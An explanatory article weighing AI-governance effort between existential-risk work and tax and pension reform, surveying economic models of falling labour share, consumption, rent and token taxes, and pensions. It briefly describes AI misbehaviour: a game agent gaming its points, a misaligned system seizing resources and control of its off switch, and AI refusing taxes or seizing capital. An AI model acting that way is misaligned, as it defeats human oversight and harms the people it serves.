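# Tax and Pension Reform versus Existential Risk: How to Divide Effort in AI Governance

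## What the disagreement is about

AI governance means steering how societies develop and use artificial intelligence, through laws, standards, treaties, company rules and public spending. Many people in the field believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a disaster close to it, and they work to prevent that. Others, including some who share this fear, want part of the effort to go into transition policy, which means changing taxes, pensions, benefits and similar institutions to help a society cope with the spread of advanced AI. Most of these institutions depend on wages, which would shrink if AI replaced workers. The dispute is over how to divide limited effort between the two aims.

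The choice is easiest to see in a small office. The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2026) allows a member of the US House of Representatives to employ up to eighteen permanent staff and four others, such as interns and part-timers. They answer constituents' letters, run the district office and follow every subject before Congress. Suppose a member has one vacancy and wants to use it for AI. One candidate has spent ten years on pension finance and could work out what happens to Social Security, which runs mainly on payroll taxes, if payrolls shrink. The other knows how AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and could draft a bill about it. The member can hire only one, and neither could do the other's job well.

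Larger organisations have more room to cover several fields. *Director of Policy* (2025), a job advertisement from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covered posts in several areas, including "misalignment and catastrophic risks" and "economy, workforce, and competition". Another of the group's advertisements, *Policy Analyst*, offered $80,000 to $100,000 for work on labour displacement, economic policy and related subjects. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, operates on a much larger scale. Its division for global catastrophic risks expects to make around $1 billion in grants in 2026, across AI and biosecurity.

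### The main terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions would not count if humanity could recover. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* that researchers on AI ethics sometimes use "existential" more broadly, for threats to particular people or communities.

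Much of the fear of extinction comes from the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, gives the example of a program trained to collect points in a computer racing game. Its developers expected it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. This is harmless in a game, but the worry is that a system far more capable than people could make the same mistake. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal might compete with humans for resources and for control of the off switch.

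Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one takes many years. The idea behind a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, each speeding up work on the next. The speed matters for pensions because a country that needs ten years to phase in a reform could do so during a slow takeoff but not a fast one.

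Opinion about the timing has moved quickly. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and it advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. A year later Caleb Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, reported that researchers at AI companies saw a realistic chance that AI would start improving itself in a loop within twelve to twenty-four months. The Brookings advice might still be right, but it now needs a different justification.

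Transformative AI is AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work without human help. The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a slightly stronger definition, in which unaided machines do every such task better than people. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defined it more loosely as any AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could meet Karnofsky's definition and still leave most people in work, as the industrial revolution did. Under the stricter definition, production no longer needs human workers. Even then, jobs might not all disappear at once, because Growiec and colleagues note that machines may take longer to replace people in physical work than in mental work, and that some people may be willing to work for any wage.

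The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and company stock. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the capital share in developed countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent, which leaves 60 to 80 percent for workers.

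The labour share can fall while the economy grows. Take a country with an income of 100 and a labour share of 65 percent, so that wages total 65. If AI triples the country's income but cuts the labour share to 10 percent, wages fall to 30, less than half of what they were. A government that mainly taxes wages then loses revenue, and so does a pay-as-you-go pension scheme, which funds current pensions from current workers' contributions.

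### Whether, how much, and by whom

People who argue about transition policy are often answering several questions at once:

- Does it deserve any effort from those who worry about an AI catastrophe?
- What share of the total effort should it get?
- Who should do the work?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person can believe that AI may well kill everyone and also want the finance ministry to plan how to fund pensions without wages, since the ministry's actuaries would not otherwise do alignment research. A funder can think pension reform is vital but decline to pay for it because he or she believes ministries and academic economists have it covered. That funder is considering marginal value, the good that one more unit of effort does given what others are already doing.

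Published arguments tend to shift from one question to another. Brookings advised both policymakers and AI researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, although a legislator's aide and a machine-learning researcher have very different alternatives. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) observe that AI safety research has concentrated on the risks from AI's capabilities, with comparatively little work on the economic risks. This is a fair point about one research community, but it doesn't follow that safety researchers should fill the gap, because others have been working on it. Growiec and colleagues surveyed existing proposals for universal cash payments, universal shares of capital, state-issued permits for computing power and robots, and taxes on eight different things.

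Governments have the least freedom to choose between the two causes. A state that has promised pensions has to fund them however seriously its ministers take existential risk, and its tax and pension officials would have few of the skills an AI laboratory needs. Bristow and colleagues recommend making different teams or departments responsible for different concerns. That suits a government with dozens of departments better than a House member with one staff vacancy. Even in government, it doesn't relieve the shortage of legislative time, because all the departments send their bills to the same legislature.

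Watney expects philanthropic funders to be limited more by a lack of grantmakers and policy entrepreneurs with good enough judgement than by a lack of money. If that is right, how much a tax programme takes away from work on catastrophic risk depends on who runs it. Funding a public-finance economist who would never have worked on AI safety takes away little, but using a year of an experienced AI grantmaker's time takes away a good deal more.

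Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in the field, has already made a choice of this sort by widening its remit without giving up its original concern with catastrophic risks. In July 2026 it announced, in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, that Watney would take over its work on US AI policy, while the team that had previously run it turned mainly to international policy. Watney wants the new team to talk with specialists on a wide range of problems, including labour transition and state capacity as well as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Watney also takes the catastrophic risks seriously and is "not at all confident" that the world is on track to handle them, but gives no figures for how the money will be divided between these risks and the wider remit.

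Researchers and campaigners face narrower choices. A specialist in neural networks would need years of study to contribute much to pension economics, and vice versa, so established researchers have little choice left about which to work on. Students and the people who hire them still have that choice. An advocacy group can hire for both, as Americans for Responsible Innovation has done, but it needs the same few officials to listen on both issues. A meeting about payroll taxes might earn goodwill with those officials, or it might use up goodwill that the group needed for a meeting about testing AI models.

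### The earlier quarrel over near-term and long-term AI

A similar dispute divided research on AI and society in the 2010s. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on radically more powerful systems. The near-term issues included privacy, algorithmic bias and accidents with self-driving cars. Some people who worked on them thought talk of superhuman AI was a distraction, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some futurists replied that the dangers of advanced AI were far greater than those of any near-term issue.

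Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to bring the two sides together in 2019. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* argued that the policies and collaborations people build around today's problems could greatly affect how things turn out later, so futurists had a reason to care about them. Presentists could also use the futurists' forecasting. *Bridging the gap* proposed a more political remedy, an "incompletely theorized agreement". The term comes from law and describes people who agree on what to do without having to settle their differences about why.

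In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the distinction between near- and long-term AI concerns mixes up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects on society lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. This confusion led people to argue past each other. For instance, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's case for the danger did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two differed more over how important and how feasible it was to work on the danger now.

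Pension reform for a world of transformative AI falls between the older categories of near-term and long-term issues. It concerns AI much more advanced than today's, effects lasting decades, and uncertain forecasts, which would make it a long-term issue. Yet the harm it is meant to prevent is less severe than extinction, and its tools are contribution rates and retirement ages. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that a two-way split may have led researchers to neglect issues between the immediate and the very distant, and pension reform looks like an example.

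The disagreement intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers on present-day harms objected that the signatories focused too much on speculative dangers and overlooked damage the industry was already doing. Bristow and colleagues later called the division into two camps a false binary, but they did find real differences. One was about how likely people are to build AI they cannot control. Another was about values, with safety researchers mostly wanting to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers giving priority to the worst off.

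Critics also complained that funding for existential risk came at the expense of work on current harms. Some on the safety side doubted that funding was imbalanced, and people disagreed about how much funding one cause took money from the other. Tax and pension reform raises the same problem, except that people worried about extinction may now be the ones who fear losing funding.

### What is different about taxes and pensions

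In the earlier quarrel, people's expectations of AI were a fair guide to which problems they worked on. They are a much poorer guide here, because some of the most far-reaching tax proposals come from people who expect transformative AI. Their argument depends on that expectation. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the labour share settles at a stable level if AI remains a tool that people use. Income shifts almost entirely to physical capital, such as computers and robots, only if AI can do all the essential tasks by itself.

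These economists also consider extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats existential risk and rapid growth as alternative scenarios within one analysis. A Polish research grant entitled "Will Artificial General Intelligence Bring Extinction or Cornucopia?" supported the work of Growiec and colleagues, who limit their main conclusions to a world in which AI is aligned with humans. Their equations also allow for AI that keeps its earnings. When they analyze how income is distributed within a country, they treat money that goes to an autonomous AI the same way as money that goes to foreign owners, because the country's own people receive neither.

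Much of the present argument is about that limit. Two people can agree that machines will do all the work and still disagree about whether humans will be alive, and in charge, to collect the tax. Broadly, people in AI governance have given four answers:

- Supporters of reform now expect automation to send nearly all income to the owners of capital, and they want governments to stop relying on wages before that happens, for example through the worldwide progressive tax on capital that Trammell and Patel discuss.
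- Those who put catastrophe first hold that the division of wealth among humans matters only if humans survive and keep control, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, criticises Trammell and Patel for taking for granted.
- Others see a single problem, gradual disempowerment, in which people whose work nobody needs slowly lose their influence over companies and the state along with their wages.
- Those who expect gradual change think that institutions will have time to adapt and should concentrate on AI already in use, a priority close to that of AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), in which the advocacy group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives.

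## What happens to taxes and pensions when wages shrink

How much transition policy matters depends partly on how much revenue governments would lose if wages shrank. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, compiled figures for the 27 countries of the European Union in 2023. Governments there took 37.0 percent of labour income in taxes and social contributions, but only 19.6 percent of capital income. Workers received 51.9 percent of value added, a measure of national output that leaves out taxes on products. Labour taxes therefore brought in about 19 percent of value added and capital taxes about 9 percent. (The labour share looks low next to the 60 to 80 percent that Trammell and Patel report for developed countries, partly because Bastani and colleagues count all income from self-employment as capital income.)

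The gap between the tax rates on labor and capital ranges from about 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. When income moves from workers to owners of capital, a country with a wider gap loses more revenue.

### A modest amount of automation

Bastani and colleagues use these figures to estimate what happens to European budgets if AI takes over somewhat more work and tax rates stay the same. Their model divides the economy into a private sector and public services such as health care and education. In both, AI lets machines do some tasks that only people could do before, and switching a task to machines saves 20 percent of its cost at first. In the main scenario, the share of tasks that machines do rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and by 2.5 in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, yet the deficit rises by 0.87 percent of value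 added.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the shift in income. The labour share falls by about 4.5 points, and the government loses 17.4 percent of the income that shifts, which is the gap between the EU's two tax rates. That amounts to a loss of about 0.79 percent of value added. The small remainder comes from Baumol's cost disease. In this scenario, automation raises wages throughout the economy, which makes services that need a lot of staff relatively more expensive.

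The result assumes that governments let public services grow along with demand, by 11.3 percent. If they held services at their present level, the economy would outgrow the cost and the deficit would fall by 1.54 percent of value added. The deficit would stay the same if services grew by 7.3 percent. Europeans could therefore have more operations and teaching than they do now without higher tax rates, though less than they would want at their new incomes. In the model, automating public services faster widens the deficit slightly, because the extra output all goes to owners of capital while people still want services to keep up with the bigger economy.

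The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report projects that age-related public spending in the EU will rise by 1.2 percent of GDP between 2022 and 2070. The deficit increase in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario is about two-thirds as large. That is a serious but familiar kind of budget problem, and higher taxes or user fees could close the gap. These scenarios are not forecasts, and they assume full employment. If automation put people out of work, governments would also lose the taxes those people paid and have to pay them benefits.

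The outlook is worse for countries that import their AI. If foreign investors own all the machines that automation adds, and each country taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 percent of value added, even if the government holds public services fixed. If countries instead tax capital income where the machines operate, the deficit rises by 0.8 percent if services grow and 0.2 percent if they stay fixed. A European finance ministry might gain more from settling where AI profits are taxed than from creating a special tax on AI.

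### When output doubles and wages stand still

Transformative AI would shift far more income than this. If output doubled from 100 to 200 while the labour share fell from 60 to 30 percent, total wages would stay at 60.

At the EU's tax rates, the government still collects 22 from wages. Capital income has grown from 40 to 140, so revenue from capital taxes rises from 8 to 27. Combined revenue rises from 30 to about 50, but falls from 30 percent of output to 25. The government can still buy everything it bought before, with plenty left over. It runs short only if its commitments grow with the economy, as spending on health care and pensions often does. If the labour share had halved without any growth, revenue from these taxes would have fallen by about a sixth.

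So a falling labour share does the most damage when growth is weak. It is possible to have a labour share close to zero and wages as high as today's, as Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows. In Restrepo's model, AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep growing unless the supply of that work grows too. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work alongside any people who still do it. From then on, a worker contributes only what it would cost to have a computer do the same job. If all work is of this kind, output is

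Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the computing power of all the machines, H is the computing power they would need to replace all the workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Labour's share is H / (Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. At the low estimate, eight billion brains perform roughly 10^26 operations per second. Computing power would have to grow about a millionfold before labour's share in this formula fell to 9 percent. Much less growth would be needed if AI can do a person's job with fewer operations than a brain uses.

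Total wages do not fall below their old level in this model. A representative thousand workers could leave the AI economy, go on producing things in the old way, and earn what they used to earn, so a well-functioning market has to pay them at least that much. People in particular occupations could still lose most of their income.

The argument fails if people and AI compete for something else that is scarce, such as land or energy, because the thousand workers would have to outbid data centres. Restrepo expects AI to help expand such supplies, which would limit the damage. Machines can also be scarce for a while. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, wages rise by 2.8 percent if the stock of machines can grow freely, but fall by 9 to 10 percent if it stays fixed.

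### From taxing wages to taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a government could raise from wages as the labour share falls. Let α be the capital share. Let ε measure how strongly people respond to taxes, so that when their take-home share of pay falls by 1 percent they work about ε percent less. The maximum labour-tax revenue, as a share of output, is

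(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the most a tax on wages can raise is 46 percent of output when the capital share is 40 percent. That maximum falls to 26 percent when the capital share is 70 percent and to 5 percent when it is 95 percent. The United States raises about 25 percent of GDP from all taxes. With a labour share of 30 percent, it would have to take more than 80 percent of wages to raise that much from wages alone.

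Korinek and Lockwood want consumption taxes to take over at this point. A permanent 25 percent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 percent tax on existing wealth, because people's money buys a fifth less wherever it came from. A consumption tax therefore also falls on owners of capital who earn no wages. The United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its present taxes.

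The alternative is to tax the income from capital, and the standard objection is that this penalises people for waiting to spend. At a return of 5 percent, savings of 100 grow to 432 in thirty years. A 40 percent tax on the return cuts it to 3 percent and the final sum to 243. The tax therefore reduces what the saver can spend after one year by 2 percent, and what the saver can spend after thirty years by 44 percent. People respond by saving less, and the economy ends up with fewer machines. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same proportion whenever people spend, so it does not change the reward for saving.

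Korinek and Lockwood prove that everyone could gain if a government replaced a tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power stays constant over their lives. Someone too poor to save, or unable to borrow, might lose from the change. Raising a consumption tax without warning also burdens people who have already saved, which matters for pensions.

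In theory, a government in an economy with no labour at all could raise the consumption tax without limit and pay out the proceeds equally, until everyone consumes the same amount. Nobody could run such a tax in practice, because people would evade it or do more for themselves at home. A tax on dishwashers, for instance, encourages people to wash dishes by hand. Taxing some goods more heavily than others could partly offset this, though economists now mostly reject that approach for rich countries. Once consumption taxes reach their practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on ordinary capital income as a second-best way to redistribute.

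### Taxing rents

The objection about saving does not apply to economic rent, which is capital income above what was needed to bring about an investment or activity. A government can therefore tax it without discouraging anything. The owner of a bare plot of land who collects 100 a year in rent will still let it if the government takes 80, since leaving it empty earns nothing. But if investors need a return of 10 percent to build a data centre and the tax leaves them with 7 percent, they will not build it.

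Companies can earn rents too. If an AI company would have made an investment for a profit of 10 but earns 30 because it has no serious competitor, the extra 20 is rent. In practice, rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Investors who back ten AI companies, nine of which fail, need a very high return on the tenth. If the government taxes away most of that return as rent, they won't invest in more companies like these.

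A cash-flow tax avoids part of this problem by making the government, in effect, a silent partner. Suppose the rate is 30 percent and a company invests 100. It deducts the full amount immediately and saves 30 in tax, so the company has put in 70 and the government 30. If the investment pays back 110, the company keeps 77 and the government gets 33, so both earn the normal return of 10 percent. If it pays back 150, the government gets 45, which is 12 more than before. That 12 is 30 percent of the rent, the 40 earned above the normal return. For this to work, the government must also pay out when companies make losses, which Korinek and Lockwood say is difficult to implement.

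Rents have so far been a small tax base. Growiec and colleagues, citing Trammell and Patel, put the share of income that goes to natural resources at less than 5 percent. AI could create larger rents, for instance if a few companies dominate the market or control data that nobody else can reproduce. Korinek and Lockwood also mention radio spectrum, satellite orbits and deposits of rare earths. If rents became a large part of capital income, governments could tax them to replace much of the lost wage tax without slowing growth. Learning how to measure rents before then would be useful.

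### Taxing AI that keeps its earnings

Consumption taxes raise revenue only if people consume the output. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider a later stage dominated by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By then, AI systems might own most of the capital and use most of their output to build more. Alternatively, a handful of human owners could have so much that they reinvested nearly everything. In either case, there would be little human spending to tax.

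Their model has a single AI that owns all the capital. Each year it spends some of its output on its own goals. The government takes a fraction τ of what is left, people live on that revenue, and the AI reinvests the remainder. Taking more now leaves less to grow, as with a forest that someone harvests for timber. People value each year's consumption β times as much as the previous year's, and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume. The government then has to choose the τ that maximises

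ln τ + (β / (1 − β)) × ln(1 − τ)

The first part is the gain from taxing more each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The maximum is at τ = 1 − β. Economists commonly put people's discount rate at around 4 percent a year, which makes β about 0.96 and the best tax rate about 4 percent. The AI's productivity and goals don't affect the best tax rate, because they change human consumption by the same proportion whatever τ is.

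The 4 percent applies to the entire stock of capital, including the year's returns, and not just to profits. Suppose a stock of 1,000 grows to 1,200 in a year after the AI's own spending. The tax is 48, which is 24 percent of the year's gain of 200. The best rate also depends on the assumption about satisfaction. If people are less willing to put off consumption in return for more later, the best rate for the same stock rises to about 11 percent, which is a tax of 127 on the gain of 200.

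The corporate income tax might be a starting point, because it already applies to legal entities that are not people. However, it lets companies deduct depreciation and interest. These deductions come close to exempting the normal return on capital, which is the income a tax on AI would have to reach. A bigger difficulty is that the model assumes the AI pays. An AI that owned the whole economy would have a good deal of power to refuse, so the 4 percent is useful only if humans can still enforce their laws.

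### Which policies reduce inequality in the long run

Growiec and colleagues compare policies by how much they would reduce inequality. In their framework, full automation sends nearly all income to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital because this hardware becomes the scarce input. Production needs both hardware and instructions. AI software can supply the instructions, but it is easy to copy, so there is soon more of it than the available hardware can run. Its share of income eventually falls towards zero, as the workers' share does, although AI companies might earn an enormous share before then.

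Ownership of capital is much more unequal than income from work. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

If the government taxes capital income at a rate τ and pays out the revenue equally, the long-run variance of incomes in this framework is proportional to (1 − τ)², so a 30 percent tax would cut it roughly in half. Universal basic capital could produce the same distribution of income by giving everyone a stake in the hardware, as long as people could not sell their stakes. Universal basic capital would also grow automatically with the economy. With a basic income financed by taxes, the original owners keep the capital, so they have a reason to hide it and to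 lobby for smaller payments. State-issued permits for computers and robots would work much like a capital tax.

The table shows this ranking beside Korinek and Lockwood's advice. It assumes that the government pays out the revenue from each tax as a basic income.

| Policy | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it | Long-run effect on income inequality under full automation, according to Growiec and colleagues |
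| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | Before wages decline, as preparation | Reduces it, and makes ownership more equal |
| Tax on computing hardware and robots | Mainly once AI keeps its earnings | Reduces it |
| Tax on land | Increasingly, as the labour share falls | Reduces it, but less certainly |
| Consumption tax | As the main tax once wages dwindle | Reduces it, but by less |
| Token tax | While humans are still the main consumers, and only on what they buy for themselves | None |

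The two papers disagree most about taxing capital while people are still the main consumers. Growiec and colleagues leave saving decisions out of their framework, so they don't rank a tax lower for discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood take that effect into account and hope to avoid it with consumption taxes. Which advice is better depends on how high a consumption tax can go before people evade it on a large scale. If the practical limit is low, capital should be taxed as well under Korinek and Lockwood's own theory, and the disagreement mostly disappears.

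Growiec and colleagues also discuss a tax on energy, which AI needs in large amounts and governments can already meter. Singling out the energy that AI uses is harder. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a search engine whose results later serve as training data, and ask whether the electricity used to produce those results should count as AI energy use.

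### The dispute over token taxes

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, charged on the tokens (units of text or data) they process. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to the AI provider's bill. At 10 percent, the provider would owe the government 10 cents for every dollar it charges for tokens. They would exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold and businesses that use AI to make other products.

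They see two main advantages. The tax would go to the customer's country, so countries without their own AI companies would get some revenue even if the model ran in a tax haven. It might also be enforceable, because most AI providers run their models in data centres belonging to large cloud companies. These companies could check the provider's token counts against their own records. If that failed, the government could charge a standard amount for each type of model, a method Norway has used against tax evasion. As a last resort, auditors could inspect how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods.

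Growiec and colleagues agree that a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps by more than a capital tax would, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. But they object that in the long run the tax would have almost nothing to redistribute. They treat it as a tax on income from AI software, and in their framework that income becomes a negligible share of the economy as software grows plentiful.

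How far this applies to the actual proposal depends on what the price of a token covers. An AI provider's bill covers chips and electricity as well as software, so a tax set as a percentage of the bill falls partly on the hardware that Growiec and colleagues expect to become more valuable, and that part of the tax base would remain. Timing is also a problem, because Irwin and colleagues suggest introducing the tax only once AI is producing transformative growth, to avoid holding back innovation. By then, the best years for taxing software might already be passing.

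The exemption for businesses seems a more serious weakness. Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI. The government loses the taxes on their wages, and the company owes no token tax because it uses the AI to produce insurance. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but it would not do so here. Removing the exemption would fix that, but it would also make AI more expensive to use in production, which is the distortion Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid. An ordinary value-added tax on insurance would at least raise revenue from what the AI produced.

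Irwin and colleagues also compare the token tax with a tax on computing operations. If a provider finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations falls by half, but they say the token tax stays the same. That is true if the token tax is a fixed charge per token. But they propose a percentage tax, which would also fall if the provider passed on the saving to its customers.

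The United States could also threaten tariffs over token taxes, as it did when European countries introduced taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries act together. Even so, a token tax looks like a small addition to the consumption taxes most countries already have, and is unlikely to replace taxes on wages.

### Pay-as-you-go pensions

A pay-as-you-go pension scheme balances when workers pay in as much as pensioners take out. The contribution rate it needs is

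(average pension × number of retirees) / (average wage × number of workers)

The wage bill is the denominator of this fraction. With three workers for each retiree and an average pension of 45 percent of the average wage, the rate is 15 percent. If the wage bill falls by a third and pensions stay the same, the rate must rise to 22.5 percent. If the government keeps the rate at 15 percent instead, the average pension must fall from 45 to 30 percent of the old average wage.

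Many countries link pensions to average wages, which protects the scheme when pay falls but not when jobs are lost. If everyone's pay falls by a third, pensions also fall by a third, and the rate can stay at 15 percent. If a third of workers lose their jobs and the rest keep their pay, the average wage stays the same, so pensions do too, and the rate has to rise to 22.5 percent.

Faster growth could keep the scheme funded. The wage bill is the labour share multiplied by output, so it holds steady if output grows by the same factor as the labour share shrinks. Output would have to double if the labour share fell from 60 to 30 percent, and grow sixfold if it fell to 10 percent. If output tripled while the labour share halved, the wage bill would rise by half, and a contribution rate of 10 percent would pay for the same pensions.

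Pensioners would fall behind everyone who owned capital, though. In the earlier example, where output doubles from 100 to 200 and wages stay at 60, a contribution rate of 15 percent raises 9 both before and after. Pensions keep their purchasing power, but their share of output drops from 9 to 4.5 percent. To restore that share, the scheme needs another 9. The country could easily afford this with a tax of about 6.4 percent on capital income, whereas taking it from wages would double the contribution rate to 30 percent.

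Bastani and colleagues find something similar on a smaller scale. Cash benefits in the EU, including pensions, were 17.6 percent of value added in 2023. In the main scenario, this share falls by about 2.0 percentage points if benefits rise only with prices and by about 1.5 points if they rise with wages. Either saving is larger than the 0.87-point rise in the deficit. People who live on benefits bear the cost, because their payments grow by at most 2.8 percent while value added grows by 12.6 percent.

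The growth also has to come in time. If wages fell by about 10 percent before companies had built enough machines to raise output, a 15 percent contribution rate would have to rise to nearly 17 percent. Restrepo expects a smooth transition if computing power limits automation, because people can then move gradually into other work. If automation is limited instead by the tasks AI can do, each breakthrough could suddenly cut some workers' wages. To get through such a drop, a pension scheme would need reserves or the ability to borrow.

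### Funded pensions

A funded pension scheme pays pensions from assets saved and invested earlier. If automation moves income from workers to capital, such a scheme can protect its members, but only if it owns the capital that gains. For example, if AI companies rise tenfold in value and everything else loses a fifth, a fund worth 100 with 5 invested in AI companies grows to 126, while a fund of the same size with no AI companies falls to 80. Many AI companies may also make their largest gains while privately owned, before an ordinary pension fund can buy their shares.

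Asset prices matter as well as profits. A fund that buys AI companies after investors have bid up their shares may earn little, even if AI does everything they expected. Rapid growth could also raise interest rates, which would lower the value of bonds the fund already holds. A bond that pays 3 a year forever is worth 100 when the interest rate is 3 percent, but only 50 at 6 percent.

Finally, the fund must be able to keep what it owns. A government short of revenue might tax capital heavily to support people without savings. Even a 25 percent consumption tax would reduce what a retired person's savings could buy by a fifth, so a reform that helps pensioners without savings may hurt those who have them. Growiec and colleagues describe a more drastic scenario in which AI seizes all physical capital and decides what income people receive. Neither kind of pension scheme would then offer any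 security.

People also need wages to save for a funded pension. Someone about to retire may already own a large fund, but a twenty-year-old who never finds steady work will not build one up. A government could save on that person's behalf through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, which Korinek and Lockwood recommend starting before wages decline. They see it as insurance because the fund earns most if AI transforms the economy, which is when revenue from taxing wages falls. If AI disappoints, the fund earns less, but the country can still tax wages.

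## The case for reforming taxes and pensions now

Trammell and Patel make the most far-reaching argument for reform in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They think full automation would concentrate wealth so heavily that a worldwide tax on capital would be almost the only way to limit inequality. Other supporters assume much less. They worry about futures in which people keep control of AI but lose their jobs, and about the political damage that could follow.

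### How full automation would concentrate wealth

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital needed workers to operate it, so as the rich accumulated capital, labor became relatively scarce. Returns therefore fell and wages rose, which kept inequality in check.

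The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. In a standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

(capital per worker)^((σ − 1) / σ)

Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25 percent. If σ is 2, it rises to about 49 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have not been an easy substitute for workers, at least in the United States. They expect robots and AI to change that by doing the work that machines still need people for. They define full automation as a state in which machines are plentiful and could make everything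 people value, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, even for high wages, but nearly all income would go to owners of capital.

Most people own little capital that is useful for building robots or running data centres. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the poorest half hold around half of their wealth in property, usually their homes, which are no use for either purpose. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1 percent. Private companies, which few people can invest in, have grown from 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent.

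Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving and returns would push inequality higher still, because even small ones compound. After a century, a fortune that grows by 12 percent a year will be six times as large as one that started equal and grew by 10 percent. In the past, heirs squandered fortunes and new entrepreneurs overtook old families. Trammell and Patel expect both to happen less, because trusts can stop heirs from spending and future entrepreneurs may be AI systems that somebody owns. People without capital could no longer catch up by working, and poor countries would lose their main route to growth, which is moving underused workers into more productive jobs.

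Their remedy is to tax capital, especially large inheritances, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Countries would have to cooperate, since rapid growth makes it easier for investors to leave. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and, when one raises its tax, leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years at a return of 5 percent, but in less than a year at a return of 100 percent.

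All this assumes that human governments can still make owners pay. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because nobody will need high pay as an incentive to work hard. They admit that people might lose political power once the economy no longer needs them. They tentatively suggest that people could still have a say if they kept the ability to cause serious damage, but this is a weak plan. They make no claim about when full automation will arrive, so their argument does not by itself show that governments should act now.

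### How far the labour share could fall

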